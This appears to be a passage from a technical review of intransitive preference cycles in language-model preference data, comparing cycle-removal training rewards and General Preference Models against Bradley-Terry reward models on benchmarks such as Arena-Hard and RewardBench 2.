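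If people's choices are about as unstable as their ratings, that instability would produce many label cycles. Suppose the difference between two ratings of the same response has a standard deviation of 20 points, and people choose whichever response they would rate higher at that moment. With independent, normally distributed errors, they would choose the worse response 31% of the time when the two responses' true ratings are 10 points apart. Direct comparisons may be more stable than separate ratings because people can look at both responses together.

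### Fast and slow choices

Response times can help separate close decisions from settled ones, because people usually take longer when two options are nearly equal. In the experiment with tilted bars that Xing analysed, the average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when they differed most. The response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with 0.0001 bits for a single choice.

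*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) applied this idea to two earlier experiments in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries. If a cycle comes from noise, at least one of its choices should be close, and therefore slow. The paper called a choice fast if its average response time was below that person's median.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
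|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles in which the person's majority choices were intransitive | 20.6% | 15.4% |
| Share of those in which every choice was fast | 54% | 90% |

If speed were unrelated to cycles, all three choices in a cycle would be fast only about one time in eight. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also developed a formal test that combines choice frequencies with response times and allows for any distribution of noise. They conclude that many of the cycles reflect intransitive preferences and that no model of transitive preferences with noise can explain them.

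Response times could be used to detect changing rankings, as in the case of the adviser who picks the closest meeting place. If the closest place each day has a value of 2, the next 1 and the farthest 0, the alumni centre is worth 1 more than the library on two days out of three and 2 less on the third. The average difference is zero, although the adviser chooses the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. If bigger differences lead to faster choices, the adviser will choose the library less often but more quickly. Someone who really prefers the alumni centre and sometimes picks the library by mistake should be slow when doing so.

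The method assumes that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. That link may be weak for long texts, because labellers spend much of the time reading. A labeller who misses a subtle error may also choose quickly and wrongly, so a cycle of fast choices could come from inattention. Comparing each labeller's times on texts of similar length would help with differences in reading time but not with missed errors.

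### Data that would separate the explanations

| Possible cause of a cycle | Data to collect | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | Repeated labels from the same person on the same pairs | The person's answers vary, and the cycle disappears as labels accumulate |
| Different people with different rankings | All three pairs labelled by each person, more than once | Each person has a stable ranking, and only the combined votes form a cycle |
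| Changing criteria | Labels with a stated criterion, such as accuracy or brevity | The cycle disappears when the criterion is fixed |
| Order or wording effects | The same pairs in both orders and in equivalent wordings | The cycle weakens or reverses when the presentation changes |
| Missed errors | The same pairs again with more time or expert help | The majority changes on the pair with the hidden error |
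| Intransitive preferences in one person | All of the above for the same person | The same cycle recurs across sessions with everything else fixed |

Detecting a cycle reliably takes many labels. Suppose each response in a cycle of three has a 60% chance of beating the next. About 50 independent labels per pair would give an 80% chance of rejecting the Bradley-Terry model at the 5% level, if the direction of the cycle was predicted in advance. Showing that all three majorities are real takes about 240 labels per pair, or about 960 if the true probabilities are 55%. Researchers who search thousands of triples for the most cyclic one also need fresh labels to confirm it, because some triples will look strongly cyclic by chance.

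Few preference data sets come close to this. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the same person rarely judges the same output twice in the more widely used data sets.

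## How common are cycles in language-model preference data, and does removing them help?

Most public preference data sets cannot contain cycles because of their format. A cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt and a separate choice between each pair. Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues have only two responses per prompt, and each Chatbot Arena vote compares only two. The cycles between chatbots that Xing looked for can appear only when votes on different prompts are pooled.

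Data sets with more responses per prompt often get their labels from rankings, as InstructGPT did, or from scores, and neither can produce cycles. Nectar, for example, has 183,000 prompts with seven responses each. Its labelling prompt asks a language model to compare all 21 pairs and then write a single ranking (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*). The ranking is consistent even if the comparisons before it contained a cycle.

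In HelpSteer2, people rate each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. Adding up each response's ratings gives a ranking without cycles. A developer who instead compared responses in pairs, choosing the one that wins on more qualities, could get a cycle, as May's students did when choosing between marriage partners.

The largest human data sets use website comments. SHP-2 covers 4.8 million responses from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and treats a comment as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. Cycles are impossible under this rule, because a comment would need a higher score than itself. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, drawn from SHP-2 and two smaller sources that hold only about 53,000 judgements. More than 95% of its labels therefore come from comment scores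 and can't show whether people's preferences are cyclic.

| Data set | Where the labels come from | Can labels on one prompt form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues, Chatbot Arena | One choice between two responses | No |
| UltraFeedback | A model's scores for four responses | No, if one score decides each pair |
| HelpSteer2 | Human ratings of each response | No, if one total decides each pair |
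| Nectar | A model's ranking of seven responses | No |
| SHP-2 | Scores and dates of comments | No |
| MT-Bench human votes | Separate votes on pairs of six responses | Yes |
| MR²Bench-Video | Separate votes on pairs from 19 models | Yes |

Human evidence on cycles can be sparse even when a dataset's format allows them, as in MT-Bench. Its 80 two-turn questions, each answered by six models, give 2,400 possible comparisons. People voted on 1,814 of these, with an average of fewer than two votes each. As a result, many of the cycles in these votes would depend on single labels.

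### How often do model judges choose in a circle?

Researchers can fill in the missing comparisons by asking a language model to judge every pair. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, did this with RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one good response and three worse ones. The six comparisons among the four responses contained at least one cycle in 5.0% of sets when GPT-5.2 was the judge and 8.2% when DeepSeek-V3.2 was.

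Coin tosses would produce a cycle in 62.5% of such sets, because 40 of the 64 possible outcomes contain one. The judges also declared ties in about 8% of comparisons. Random ties at that rate would lower the coin-toss figure to about 53%, still far above the judges' rates.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) counted cycles among three chatbots' answers to the same instruction, using the AlpacaEval benchmark. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used responses from UltraFeedback. The table gives the rates as reported.

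| Responses judged | Judge | Reported rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | GPT-5.2 | 5.0% | Sets of four |
| RewardBench 2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | Sets of four |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Triples |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Triples |
| LFQA-HP-1M | GPT-4o | 4.7% | Testable triples |
| LFQA-HP-1M | Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | Testable triples |
| LFQA-HP-1M | Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% | Testable triples |
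| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | Samples |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% | Samples |

These numbers are not directly comparable. A set of four responses contains four triples, at most two of which can be cyclic. The RewardBench 2 rates therefore correspond to about 1% to 4% of triples.

Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as testable only if the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If B wins or loses both comparisons, the third can't complete a cycle. If every choice were a coin toss, half of the testable triples would be cycles, compared with a quarter of all triples. If the reported percentages are shares of testable triples and the responses come in random order, the percentages correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples.

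Tripathi and colleagues count any case where the judge prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. If ties are allowed, a tie between A and C would count. The rates fell to 6.0% and 8.5% when the judges considered only how well each response followed instructions.

Similar answers produce more cycles. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found the lowest rate, 4.0%, in two groups of three chatbots that included a much weaker one, and the highest, 8.5%, when all three were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate for every group was close to the 25% that coin tosses would give. GPT-3.5-Turbo also changed at least one of its three preferences for more than 96% of instructions when the order of the answers was swapped.

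The wording of the prompt also affects how often cycles appear. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried four prompts with Qwen3-32B and found cycles in 2.3% to 6.7% of sets. The prompt with the lowest rate included an instruction to declare a tie whenever in doubt, and a tie can't be part of a cycle in their count. That prompt also had the lowest accuracy on comparisons without a tie (76.8%), while the prompt with the highest cycle rate had the highest accuracy (85.7%). A low cycle rate is therefore a poor measure of a judge's quality. Xu and colleagues found that allowing ties increased intransitivity. The findings may differ because the two studies count ties differently.

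### Cycles in human votes

For *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected about 94,000 human judgements between pairs of answers that 19 models gave to 497 questions about videos. They combined the annotators' choices into a graph with 57,998 arrows, each pointing from a preferred answer to a rejected one. Removing cycles deleted 22% of the arrows, leaving 45,036.

The number of deleted arrows could be much larger or smaller than the number of cyclic triples, so it is not a cycle rate. It could be larger if the combined graph keeps arrows in both directions when two annotators disagree about a pair. Those two arrows form a cycle, and breaking it deletes an arrow even though no third answer is involved. It could be smaller because a single mistake can create many cycles. With 19 answers in a clear order, reversing the choice between the best and the worst makes 17 triples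 cyclic, and deleting that one arrow fixes them all.

The deletions show that the annotators' combined choices were far from a consistent ranking. Yang and colleagues attribute the cycles to disagreement between annotators, which could mean mistakes or differences in taste. They turned the remaining arrows into one ranking per question and used it as the correct answer in a benchmark. GPT-5 picked the best of four responses 50% of the time on these video questions, compared with 87% on a similar benchmark about images, where people ranked all the responses directly. The video questions may be harder, but some of the choices counted as errors could be cases where people also disagreed about which response was best.

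### Removing a cycle step by step

Both projects remove cycles by looking for an order of the responses that contradicts few labels. Liu, Zhang and colleagues use this method, which they call Topological Consensus Rewards, during reinforcement learning. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge compares every pair, and the program then takes four steps:

1. Draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, and leave out ties.
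2. Build an order. Put any response with no losses at the front and any with no wins at the back. If there are neither, take the response with the most wins minus losses and put it next at the front. Repeat with the remaining responses.
3. Delete every arrow that points backwards in this order.
4. Give each response a reward equal to its wins minus its losses among the arrows that remain.

Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. A and B tie with two wins and one loss each, and C and D tie with one win and two losses each. The order A, B, C, D contradicts only one label, D over A. Deleting that label breaks both ties and gives A, B, C and D rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2.

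The shortcut in step 2 doesn't always find this order. A and B each have one more win than loss, and a program that breaks the tie in favour of B can end up with B, A, C, D. It then deletes two labels and gives B the highest reward, although A beat B and deleting one label would have been enough. Finding the best order is very slow for large graphs, but four responses have only 24 possible orders, so a program could easily check them all.

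A simple cycle of three is harder to resolve because deleting any one label leaves a perfect ranking, and each choice puts a different response first. Win rates would give all three responses the same reward, so the language model would learn nothing from them. Removing one label gives rewards of 1, 0 and −1, in an order that depends only on how the program breaks ties.

Yang and colleagues use a related method, Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising. It builds one graph per annotator, combines the graphs, and then removes cycles. Combining the graphs first bases each deletion on more evidence, but annotators who are each consistent can lose some of their labels because they disagree with each other.

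### Are the deleted labels wrong?

The argument for removal is that cycles show where mistakes are. Suppose the responses have a true ranking and each label is correct with probability *p*. A label that wrongly puts a response above one *d* places better will form a cycle with each response ranked between them whenever both of the other labels are correct. The expected number of such cycles is

$$(d-1)\,p^2$$

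A correct label is part of a cycle only if at least one other label is wrong. If each label is correct with probability *p* and there are *n* responses, a correct label belongs to at most about (*n*−2)*p*(1−*p*) three-response cycles on average. A wrong label between responses near opposite ends of the ranking belongs to roughly *p*/(1−*p*) times that many, or four times as many at *p* = 0.8.

But a mistake between neighbours in the ranking (*d* = 1) creates no cycle of this kind, because it only swaps the two responses, which gives another consistent ranking. We expect these mistakes to be the most common, since neighbours are usually hardest to tell apart.

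Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested the argument by simulating groups of 8 to 12 responses with random errors in 10% to 30% of labels. On average, 85% of the labels their method deleted were wrong, compared with 20% of all labels. That share rose from 76% for groups of 8 to 92% for groups of 12.

Smaller groups contain less evidence about which labels are wrong. If three responses have a strict ranking and flip noise reverses 10% of labels, deleting one label from a cycle removes a mistake only 37% of the time, and no rule can do better without further information. With four responses, deleting as few labels as possible to break the cycles removes a mistake about 54% of the time and removes only 23% of all the mistakes.

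Real judges' mistakes may be even harder to find by looking for cycles. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-32B chose the wrong response in 14.3% of its non-tied comparisons under the prompt that produced cycles in 6.7% of sets. If those mistakes were independent flips at the same rate on every pair, at least 19% of sets would contain a cycle, even with ties in 8% of comparisons. Many of the mistakes must therefore be consistent with each other or concentrated in close comparisons. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer ranks answers by length without creating cycles, so removing cycles would not correct its mistakes.

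### Does training on cleaned labels work better?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 1,000 prompts from real conversations, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They trained the larger model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which rewards each response relative to others for the same prompt, and the smaller one with a variant called GSPO. The table shows scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 judges answers to difficult requests. The ranges are standard deviations over five training runs.

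| Source of the reward | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 49.2 ± 0.6 |
| Separate score for each response | 48.4 ± 0.9 | 50.2 ± 1.1 |
| Ranking of the whole group | 49.4 ± 1.2 | 50.8 ± 0.7 |
| Win rate in pairwise comparisons | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 51.9 ± 0.8 |
| Elo ratings | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 50.9 ± 1.5 |
| Cycle removal | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 52.5 ± 1.0 |

Cycle removal ranked first for both models, but its leads were small. For the larger model, it beat Elo ratings by 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 0.7. None of its leads over Elo ratings or win rates exceeded two standard errors.

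The results on other benchmarks are mixed. On the first turn of MT-Bench, cycle removal beat win rates by about half a point out of ten for both models, well outside the range expected by chance, but scoring each response separately did almost as well. On WritingBench, cycle removal beat win rates by 8.56 to 8.44 for the larger model, and the two methods were about level for the smaller one.

A further experiment with the larger model compared ways of handling the cycles.

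| Method | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Keep all labels and use win rates | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Delete a random label from each cycle | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Reverse a random label in each cycle | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Delete the labels that contradict the chosen order | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

Deleting labels at random made no difference, so any benefit from cycle removal must come from which labels it deletes. HodgeRank did almost as well without deleting any. When the judge compares every pair, HodgeRank scores a response by its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of responses. Without ties, these scores rise linearly with win rates, so GRPO rescales both to the same rewards. The 0.9-point gap between HodgeRank and win rates must therefore come from how they treat ties or from chance. That gap is as large as the one between cycle removal and Elo ratings.

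Cycle removal also has few opportunities to help. If a group contains no cycle, the method deletes nothing, and if there are also no ties, its rewards equal those from win rates. With the prompt used for training, the judge's choices formed a cycle in only 6.7% of RewardBench 2 sets. The rate may be higher in training, because one model writes all the responses, so they are likely to be closer in quality.

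Liu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with four judge prompts, and cycle removal beat win rates every time, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. This consistency is the best evidence for a real benefit. The lead was smallest for the prompt with the fewest cycles, as expected if removing cycles caused it, but four prompts are too few to establish a trend. The method probably helps a little when a model judge compares small groups of responses.

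### Filtering labels without looking for cycles

Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of public reward models, was trained on data cleaned in a different way. Its developers collected 40 million preference pairs. People verified some of the labels, and language models used these as a guide to check the rest, which left 26 million pairs for training. This method needs only two responses per prompt and can catch consistent mistakes that don't form cycles.

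Such filtering can still remove cycles indirectly. If a reward model is used to check the labels, its scores must contradict at least one label in every cycle. A filter that drops every contradicted label would break every cycle, whether the cycle came from a mistake or from real preferences.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2. The trained model scored 50.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 52.5 for cycle removal. This doesn't show that removing cycles is better than filtering pairs, because the two runs used different judges. The Skywork run also used GRPO, while the 52.5 matches the GSPO result. Training with win rates from Qwen3-32B gave 51.9 without any cycle removal, so most of the gap has another cause.

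### When the cycle is real

Removing cycles makes sense if they come from random errors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues assume that they mostly do, but acknowledge that responses can be better in different ways, such as accuracy and creativity, and that their method may then delete valid preferences. They argue that the poor result from reversing labels supports their assumption, but that result would be expected whether the cycles came from errors or from real preferences. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, 63% of the labels in a cycle of three are correct, so reversing one at random usually adds a mistake. If the cycle reflects real preferences, all its labels are correct and reversing any of them adds a mistake.

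Other evidence suggests that some judges' cycles are stable, though these stable preferences may still be mistakes. Xu and colleagues found cycles even among the instructions for which GPT-4-Turbo kept all three of its preferences when the answers swapped places. Chawla and colleagues' repeated comparisons also did not match what random errors around a single ranking would produce.

Stable cycles between individual answers don't necessarily produce cycles between chatbots. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the AlpacaEval instructions, they found no majority cycle among 20 chatbots. Someone who only wants to rank chatbots may therefore have little reason to remove cycles first. But a reward model has to score individual responses, so averaging over prompts doesn't help there.

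Removing a real cycle can make a Bradley-Terry model worse. In the running example, 90% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The model predicts that 70% prefer A to C, when only 40% do. Deleting the A-C comparison as a mistake raises that prediction to almost 99%.

Cleaning can also remove the contradictions that keep Bradley-Terry rewards finite. Liu, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using wins minus losses as the reward, but a developer who trains a Bradley-Terry model on cleaned labels would rely even more on penalties and early stopping to limit the rewards.

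None of these training experiments measures how well cleaning preserves real disagreement. Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and WritingBench are all scored by a language model, so a method could do well on them while discarding the views of a large group of people. A better test would collect repeated human labels on the same triples, clean half of the labels, and check whether cleaning helps the trained model predict the other half. It would need separate results for cycles that recur in the second half and those that disappear. If cleaning improves predictions only for cycles that disappear, developers should keep the recurring ones.

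## Which models can represent cycles, and do they predict preferences better?

To represent recurring cycles, a model needs log odds that don't have to sum to zero around a cycle. Several designs allow this, and they easily beat a Bradley-Terry model on data built to contain cycles. On ordinary benchmarks they usually lead by a point or two, and that lead probably has little to do with cycles.

### Reading both responses together

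A pairwise preference model takes the prompt and two responses as one text and outputs the probability that the first response is better. Its probabilities for A over B and B over C don't constrain its probability for A over C, so it can represent any cycle sum. It can also use different criteria for different pairs, such as favoring the shorter response when two responses differ mainly in length.

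Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, object to the amount of computation that pairwise comparison takes. Comparing every pair among *K* responses takes *K*(*K*−1)/2 runs of the network, whereas a reward model needs *K* runs. For 64 responses, that is 2,016 runs instead of 64. A knockout tournament would need only 63 runs, but if there is a cycle, the winner depends on the order of the comparisons. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then C wins when A and B are compared first, and A wins when B and C are compared first.

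The predicted preference can also change when the two responses swap places, because a language model encodes position and processes text from left to right. Suppose the log odds should favor A by 0.5, but the model adds 0.8 for whichever response comes first. It then predicts a 79% chance that A is preferred when A comes first, and a 57% chance that B is preferred when B comes first. Developers shuffle the order during training, but Zhang and colleagues say the output remains highly asymmetric. Running both orders and averaging the log odds removes the contradiction but doubles the computation.

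### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues propose a model that avoids both problems. Like a reward model, their General Preference Model reads each response separately, but it outputs a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single reward. With two numbers per response, the log odds of A over B are

$$s(A,B)=a_1b_2-a_2b_1$$

Swapping A and B only reverses the sign, which is called skew symmetry. The network runs once per response, and each comparison then takes only a few multiplications. If the second number is always 1, the formula becomes *a*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

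If we draw the vectors as arrows from a common centre, the same quantity is the product of their lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. A therefore beats B when B lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A. The model can represent rock, paper and scissors by spacing them equally around a circle, so that each beats the next one anticlockwise.

| Response | Angle | Vector | Beats |
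|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0° | (1, 0) | Scissors |
| Scissors | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) | Paper |
| Paper | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) | Rock |

Each win has log odds of 0.87, or a probability of about 70%. Doubling the lengths of all three vectors multiplies the log odds by four and raises the probability to 97%.

The running example, with preference probabilities of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A, also fits. The vectors (1, 0) for A, (0, 2.20) for B and (−1, −0.41) for C give the matching log odds of 2.20, 2.20 and 0.41. Two numbers per response can represent any preference probabilities among three responses, as long as none is exactly 0 or 1.

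Larger vectors contain several such pairs of numbers, each forming its own plane, and the model adds the products from all the planes. Vectors with 2*k* numbers each can exactly reproduce any log odds between any *k* responses (the expressiveness theorem). In the proof, one half of a response's vector marks which response it is, and the other half lists its log odds against every response, divided by two. Multiplying two such vectors takes half the required log odds from each and adds the halves together.

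Zhang and colleagues trained models that represent each response with two to eight numbers. Eight numbers are enough to represent any set of log odds among nine responses, but not every set among more than nine. The theorem also guarantees only that suitable vectors exist, and a network still has to learn to compute them from text.

In the trained models, every vector has length 1, and the network computes a scale for each plane from the prompt. This keeps the scores bounded, but a single plane can then only approximate a Bradley-Terry model with three or more different rewards. It does so by placing the responses on a narrow arc, where the sine is nearly linear.

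### Earlier versions of the idea

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics behind these models to the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who used skew-symmetric products in the early 1980s to describe intransitive preferences. In 2016 Chen and Joachims applied a similar idea to competitive matches in their blade-chest model, which gives each player a "blade" vector for attack and a "chest" vector for defence. A player gains an advantage when its blade is close to the opponent's chest and its chest is far from the opponent's blade. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) explains that the model produces rock-paper-scissors when rock's blade is at scissors' chest, scissors' blade is at paper's chest, and paper's blade is at rock's chest.

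Zhang and colleagues credit Balduzzi and colleagues with a similar 2018 result on expressiveness. To evaluate game-playing programs, Balduzzi's group split games into a transitive part and a cyclic part, much as HodgeRank splits log odds.

Mixtures of Bradley-Terry models, such as the one Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models' choices, can also represent cycles. Each component has its own transitive ranking, and a cycle appears only when the model averages the components' probabilities. Mixtures are therefore less flexible than vector models, and they can't represent the running example because it exceeds the limit on their probabilities around a cycle.

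### A response that beats the whole cycle

A single plane can't represent the rock-paper-scissors cycle together with a fourth response, D, that beats all three. Their arrows would all have to lie within half a turn anticlockwise of D's, and arrows within the same half turn can be ranked from first to last, so the three couldn't form a cycle.

Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) prove in *A Theory of Tournament Representations* that a single plane can represent any pattern of majorities unless the pattern contains a cycle of three plus an item that beats all three or loses to all three. This exception could easily matter for text, because three decent answers with different strengths might form a cycle, and a useless fourth answer would lose to all of them.

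Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, designed the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model for such cases. It adds an ordinary reward to the skew-symmetric term:

$$s(A,B)=r(A)-r(B)+c(A,B)$$

Here *c* is the score from a General Preference Model. If D has a reward of 3, the other three have rewards of 0, and all vectors have length 1 in a single plane, *c* lies between −1 and 1. D then beats each of the others with a probability between 88% and 98%, and the cycle among those three is unaffected. In the actual model, rewards have a fixed range, so this works only if the range is wide enough for the difference in rewards to outweigh the cyclic term.

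*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) already used this form in a version of the blade-chest model that combines the difference between two scalar strengths with a skew-symmetric product.

A General Preference Model with two planes can represent a cycle of any length and a response that beats all its members, with the cycle in one plane and the dominant response's lead in the other. Huang and colleagues use this construction in their own proof, yet they later make the stronger claim that, however many dimensions the model has, there is some cycle for which it can't represent such a response. To support this claim, they consider only one arrangement of the cycle, with the responses evenly spaced around the same circle in every plane, and show that no additional vector beats them all. Their objection does hold for a model with one plane.

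With a fixed number of dimensions, neither the General Preference Model nor the hybrid can represent every possible pattern of majorities among a large enough set of responses. Rajkumar and colleagues show that the number of dimensions needed for *n* items grows at least as fast as the square root of *n*. The result covers the hybrid because it is a General Preference Model with two extra numbers per response, the reward and a constant.

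The names of the two parts can also be inaccurate. The second term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero, so that no response gains from it overall. Huang and colleagues checked this in a model with one plane and found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), roughly half the length of a single vector. They acknowledge that the "cyclic" term may include part of the ranking. Its size therefore doesn't measure how intransitive the preferences are. Okahara and colleagues similarly object that vector models in general capture cycles without measuring how much of a preference is cyclic.

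### Accuracy on constructed cycles

To test whether their model can learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues made four small data sets from UltraFeedback, where each response has separate ratings for following instructions, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to one prompt that form a cycle when each pair is compared on a different criterion. For example, A might be more honest than B, B more helpful than C, and C more truthful than A. They labelled each pair by its criterion but left the criterion out of the model's input.

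The four data sets each had between 216 and 363 instances. The researchers trained both kinds of model starting from Gemma-2B-it, a small language model from Google, for 50 passes through the data.

| Criteria in the cycle | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instructions, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instructions, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
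| Instructions, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

A ranking of three responses can match at most two of the three labels in a cycle, so a single reward can score at most 66.7%. Zhang and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry model as behaving like a random guess, which fits the third row, but in the other three rows it came within about five points of that maximum.

The General Preference Model's perfect score shows that it can fit cycles. It doesn't show how often people's preferences form cycles, because these cycles come from the rule for labelling pairs and not from people's choices. A Bradley-Terry model that received the criterion as an input could fit them too. The test pairs were different from the training pairs but came from the same data set, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would do on new prompts. Zhang and colleagues give a few examples from UltraFeedback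 that they say are cyclic without a change of criterion, but the accuracy figures come from the sets in which the criterion changes.

Huang and colleagues built similar cycles and added a fourth response that was better than the other three on every chosen criterion. Three of the six comparisons involve this dominant response, and the other three form the cycle. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the dominant response, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid finished the first stage sooner and ended with higher accuracy than a General Preference Model with two planes. A model with one plane never learned the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

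Two planes can represent any log odds among four responses, so the larger General Preference Model could in principle fit everything in this test. Its lower score must come from training. A separate reward seems to make a clear winner easier to learn, which is a smaller advantage than Huang and colleagues claim in their theorem.

### Results on ordinary benchmarks

RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better of two responses to a prompt. It covers chat, harder chat questions, safety and reasoning. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model picks the one good response out of four. Both research groups trained their models on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, starting from the same two language models. The table shows average accuracy at the best vector size each group tried.

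| Benchmark and study | Base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2B-it | 74.85 | 82.29 | |
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.56 | 91.90 | |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Gemma-2B-it | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
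| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Gemma-2B-it | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The largest gain in the table is the General Preference Model's lead of 7.44 points on Gemma-2B-it. When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison, the lead fell to 1.23 points, mainly because their Bradley-Terry model scored 4.91 points higher than the original one. They didn't try the six-number vectors that had given the best original result. One possible reason for the smaller lead is the temperature, a number that scores are divided by before the loss is computed. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for the General Preference Model and list the setting only for that model, whereas Huang and colleagues used 0.1 for all the models. Retraining the Bradley-Terry model changed its score more than adding vectors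 did in any of Huang and colleagues' comparisons.

The hybrid has the highest average in all four comparisons. On RewardBench 2 with Gemma-2B-it, it beats the best General Preference Model by 1.23 points and the Bradley-Terry model by 1.70. With Llama, it beats the Bradley-Terry model by 0.85 points, and the General Preference Model ties with the Bradley-Terry model.

These margins are close to what chance could produce. RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally in the average, and some are small. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's result in the Ties domain, which tests whether a model can separate several valid answers from wrong ones. With Llama, the hybrid scored 74.51% there and the other two scored 73.53%. All the reported scores in this domain are multiples of 1/102, which suggests that it has 102 prompts and that the hybrid got one more right than the others.

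Working out the sizes of the other domains in the same way gives a standard error of about 1.3 points for a Gemma model's overall average. Comparing two models on the same prompts is more precise, because the models will agree on most prompts. But scores also vary from one training run to the next, and Huang and colleagues report a single score for each model.

The gains also vary by task. With Llama, the hybrid scored about four points higher than the Bradley-Terry model on factual accuracy and about four points lower on mathematics.

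### Do the gains come from modelling cycles?

A model can't score better on RewardBench or RewardBench 2 by representing cycles in the test labels, because a model that gives each response a single reward could score 100% on both. RewardBench compares only two responses to each prompt. RewardBench 2 compares right answers with wrong ones, and its labels don't rank the wrong answers against each other.

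Modelling cycles could still help indirectly. If the training labels contain conflicts that no reward can fit, those conflicts distort the rewards a Bradley-Terry model learns. A second term might fit those conflicts instead, leaving the rewards less distorted. Neither group tested this by measuring how cyclic the training data were.

The number of extra parameters is unlikely to explain the hybrid's gains, because each extra output adds only a few thousand weights to a network with billions. The ability to represent complicated cycles also seems an unlikely explanation, because less restricted models did worse. Apart from the rule that vectors have length 1, the hybrid with one plane is a restricted version of a General Preference Model with two planes, yet it beat that model on RewardBench 2 by 1.23 points with Gemma and 1.26 with Llama. Giving the hybrid a second plane lowered its average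 for both base models.

Both groups also tried removing parts of their models. The table shows how the hybrid's average on RewardBench 2 changed.

| Part removed | Gemma, one plane | Gemma, two planes | Llama, one plane | Llama, two planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale computed from the prompt | −1.14 | −0.36 | −0.40 | +0.37 |
| Limit on the reward | −0.52 | +0.12 | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| Vectors of length 1 | −0.79 | −0.34 | −0.97 | +0.58 |

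Huang and colleagues conclude that removing these parts makes the model worse, but in three of the twelve cases the score went up. The best Llama result in the study, 71.25, comes from a hybrid without the length rule. For Gemma with one plane, removing the prompt-based scale lowers the hybrid's score by 1.14 points to 56.49, almost the same as the General Preference Model's 56.40. Most of the headline gain therefore depends on a component that is not directly related to cycles.

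The ablations of the General Preference Model are just as mixed. Zhang and colleagues write that using vectors of length 1 consistently improves models that have the prompt-based scale. Their results support this for Llama, but with Gemma, fixing the length at 1 lowered the score for three of the four vector dimensions. The 16 Llama variants had average scores from 90.18 to 91.90, and three of them scored below the Bradley-Terry model's 90.56.

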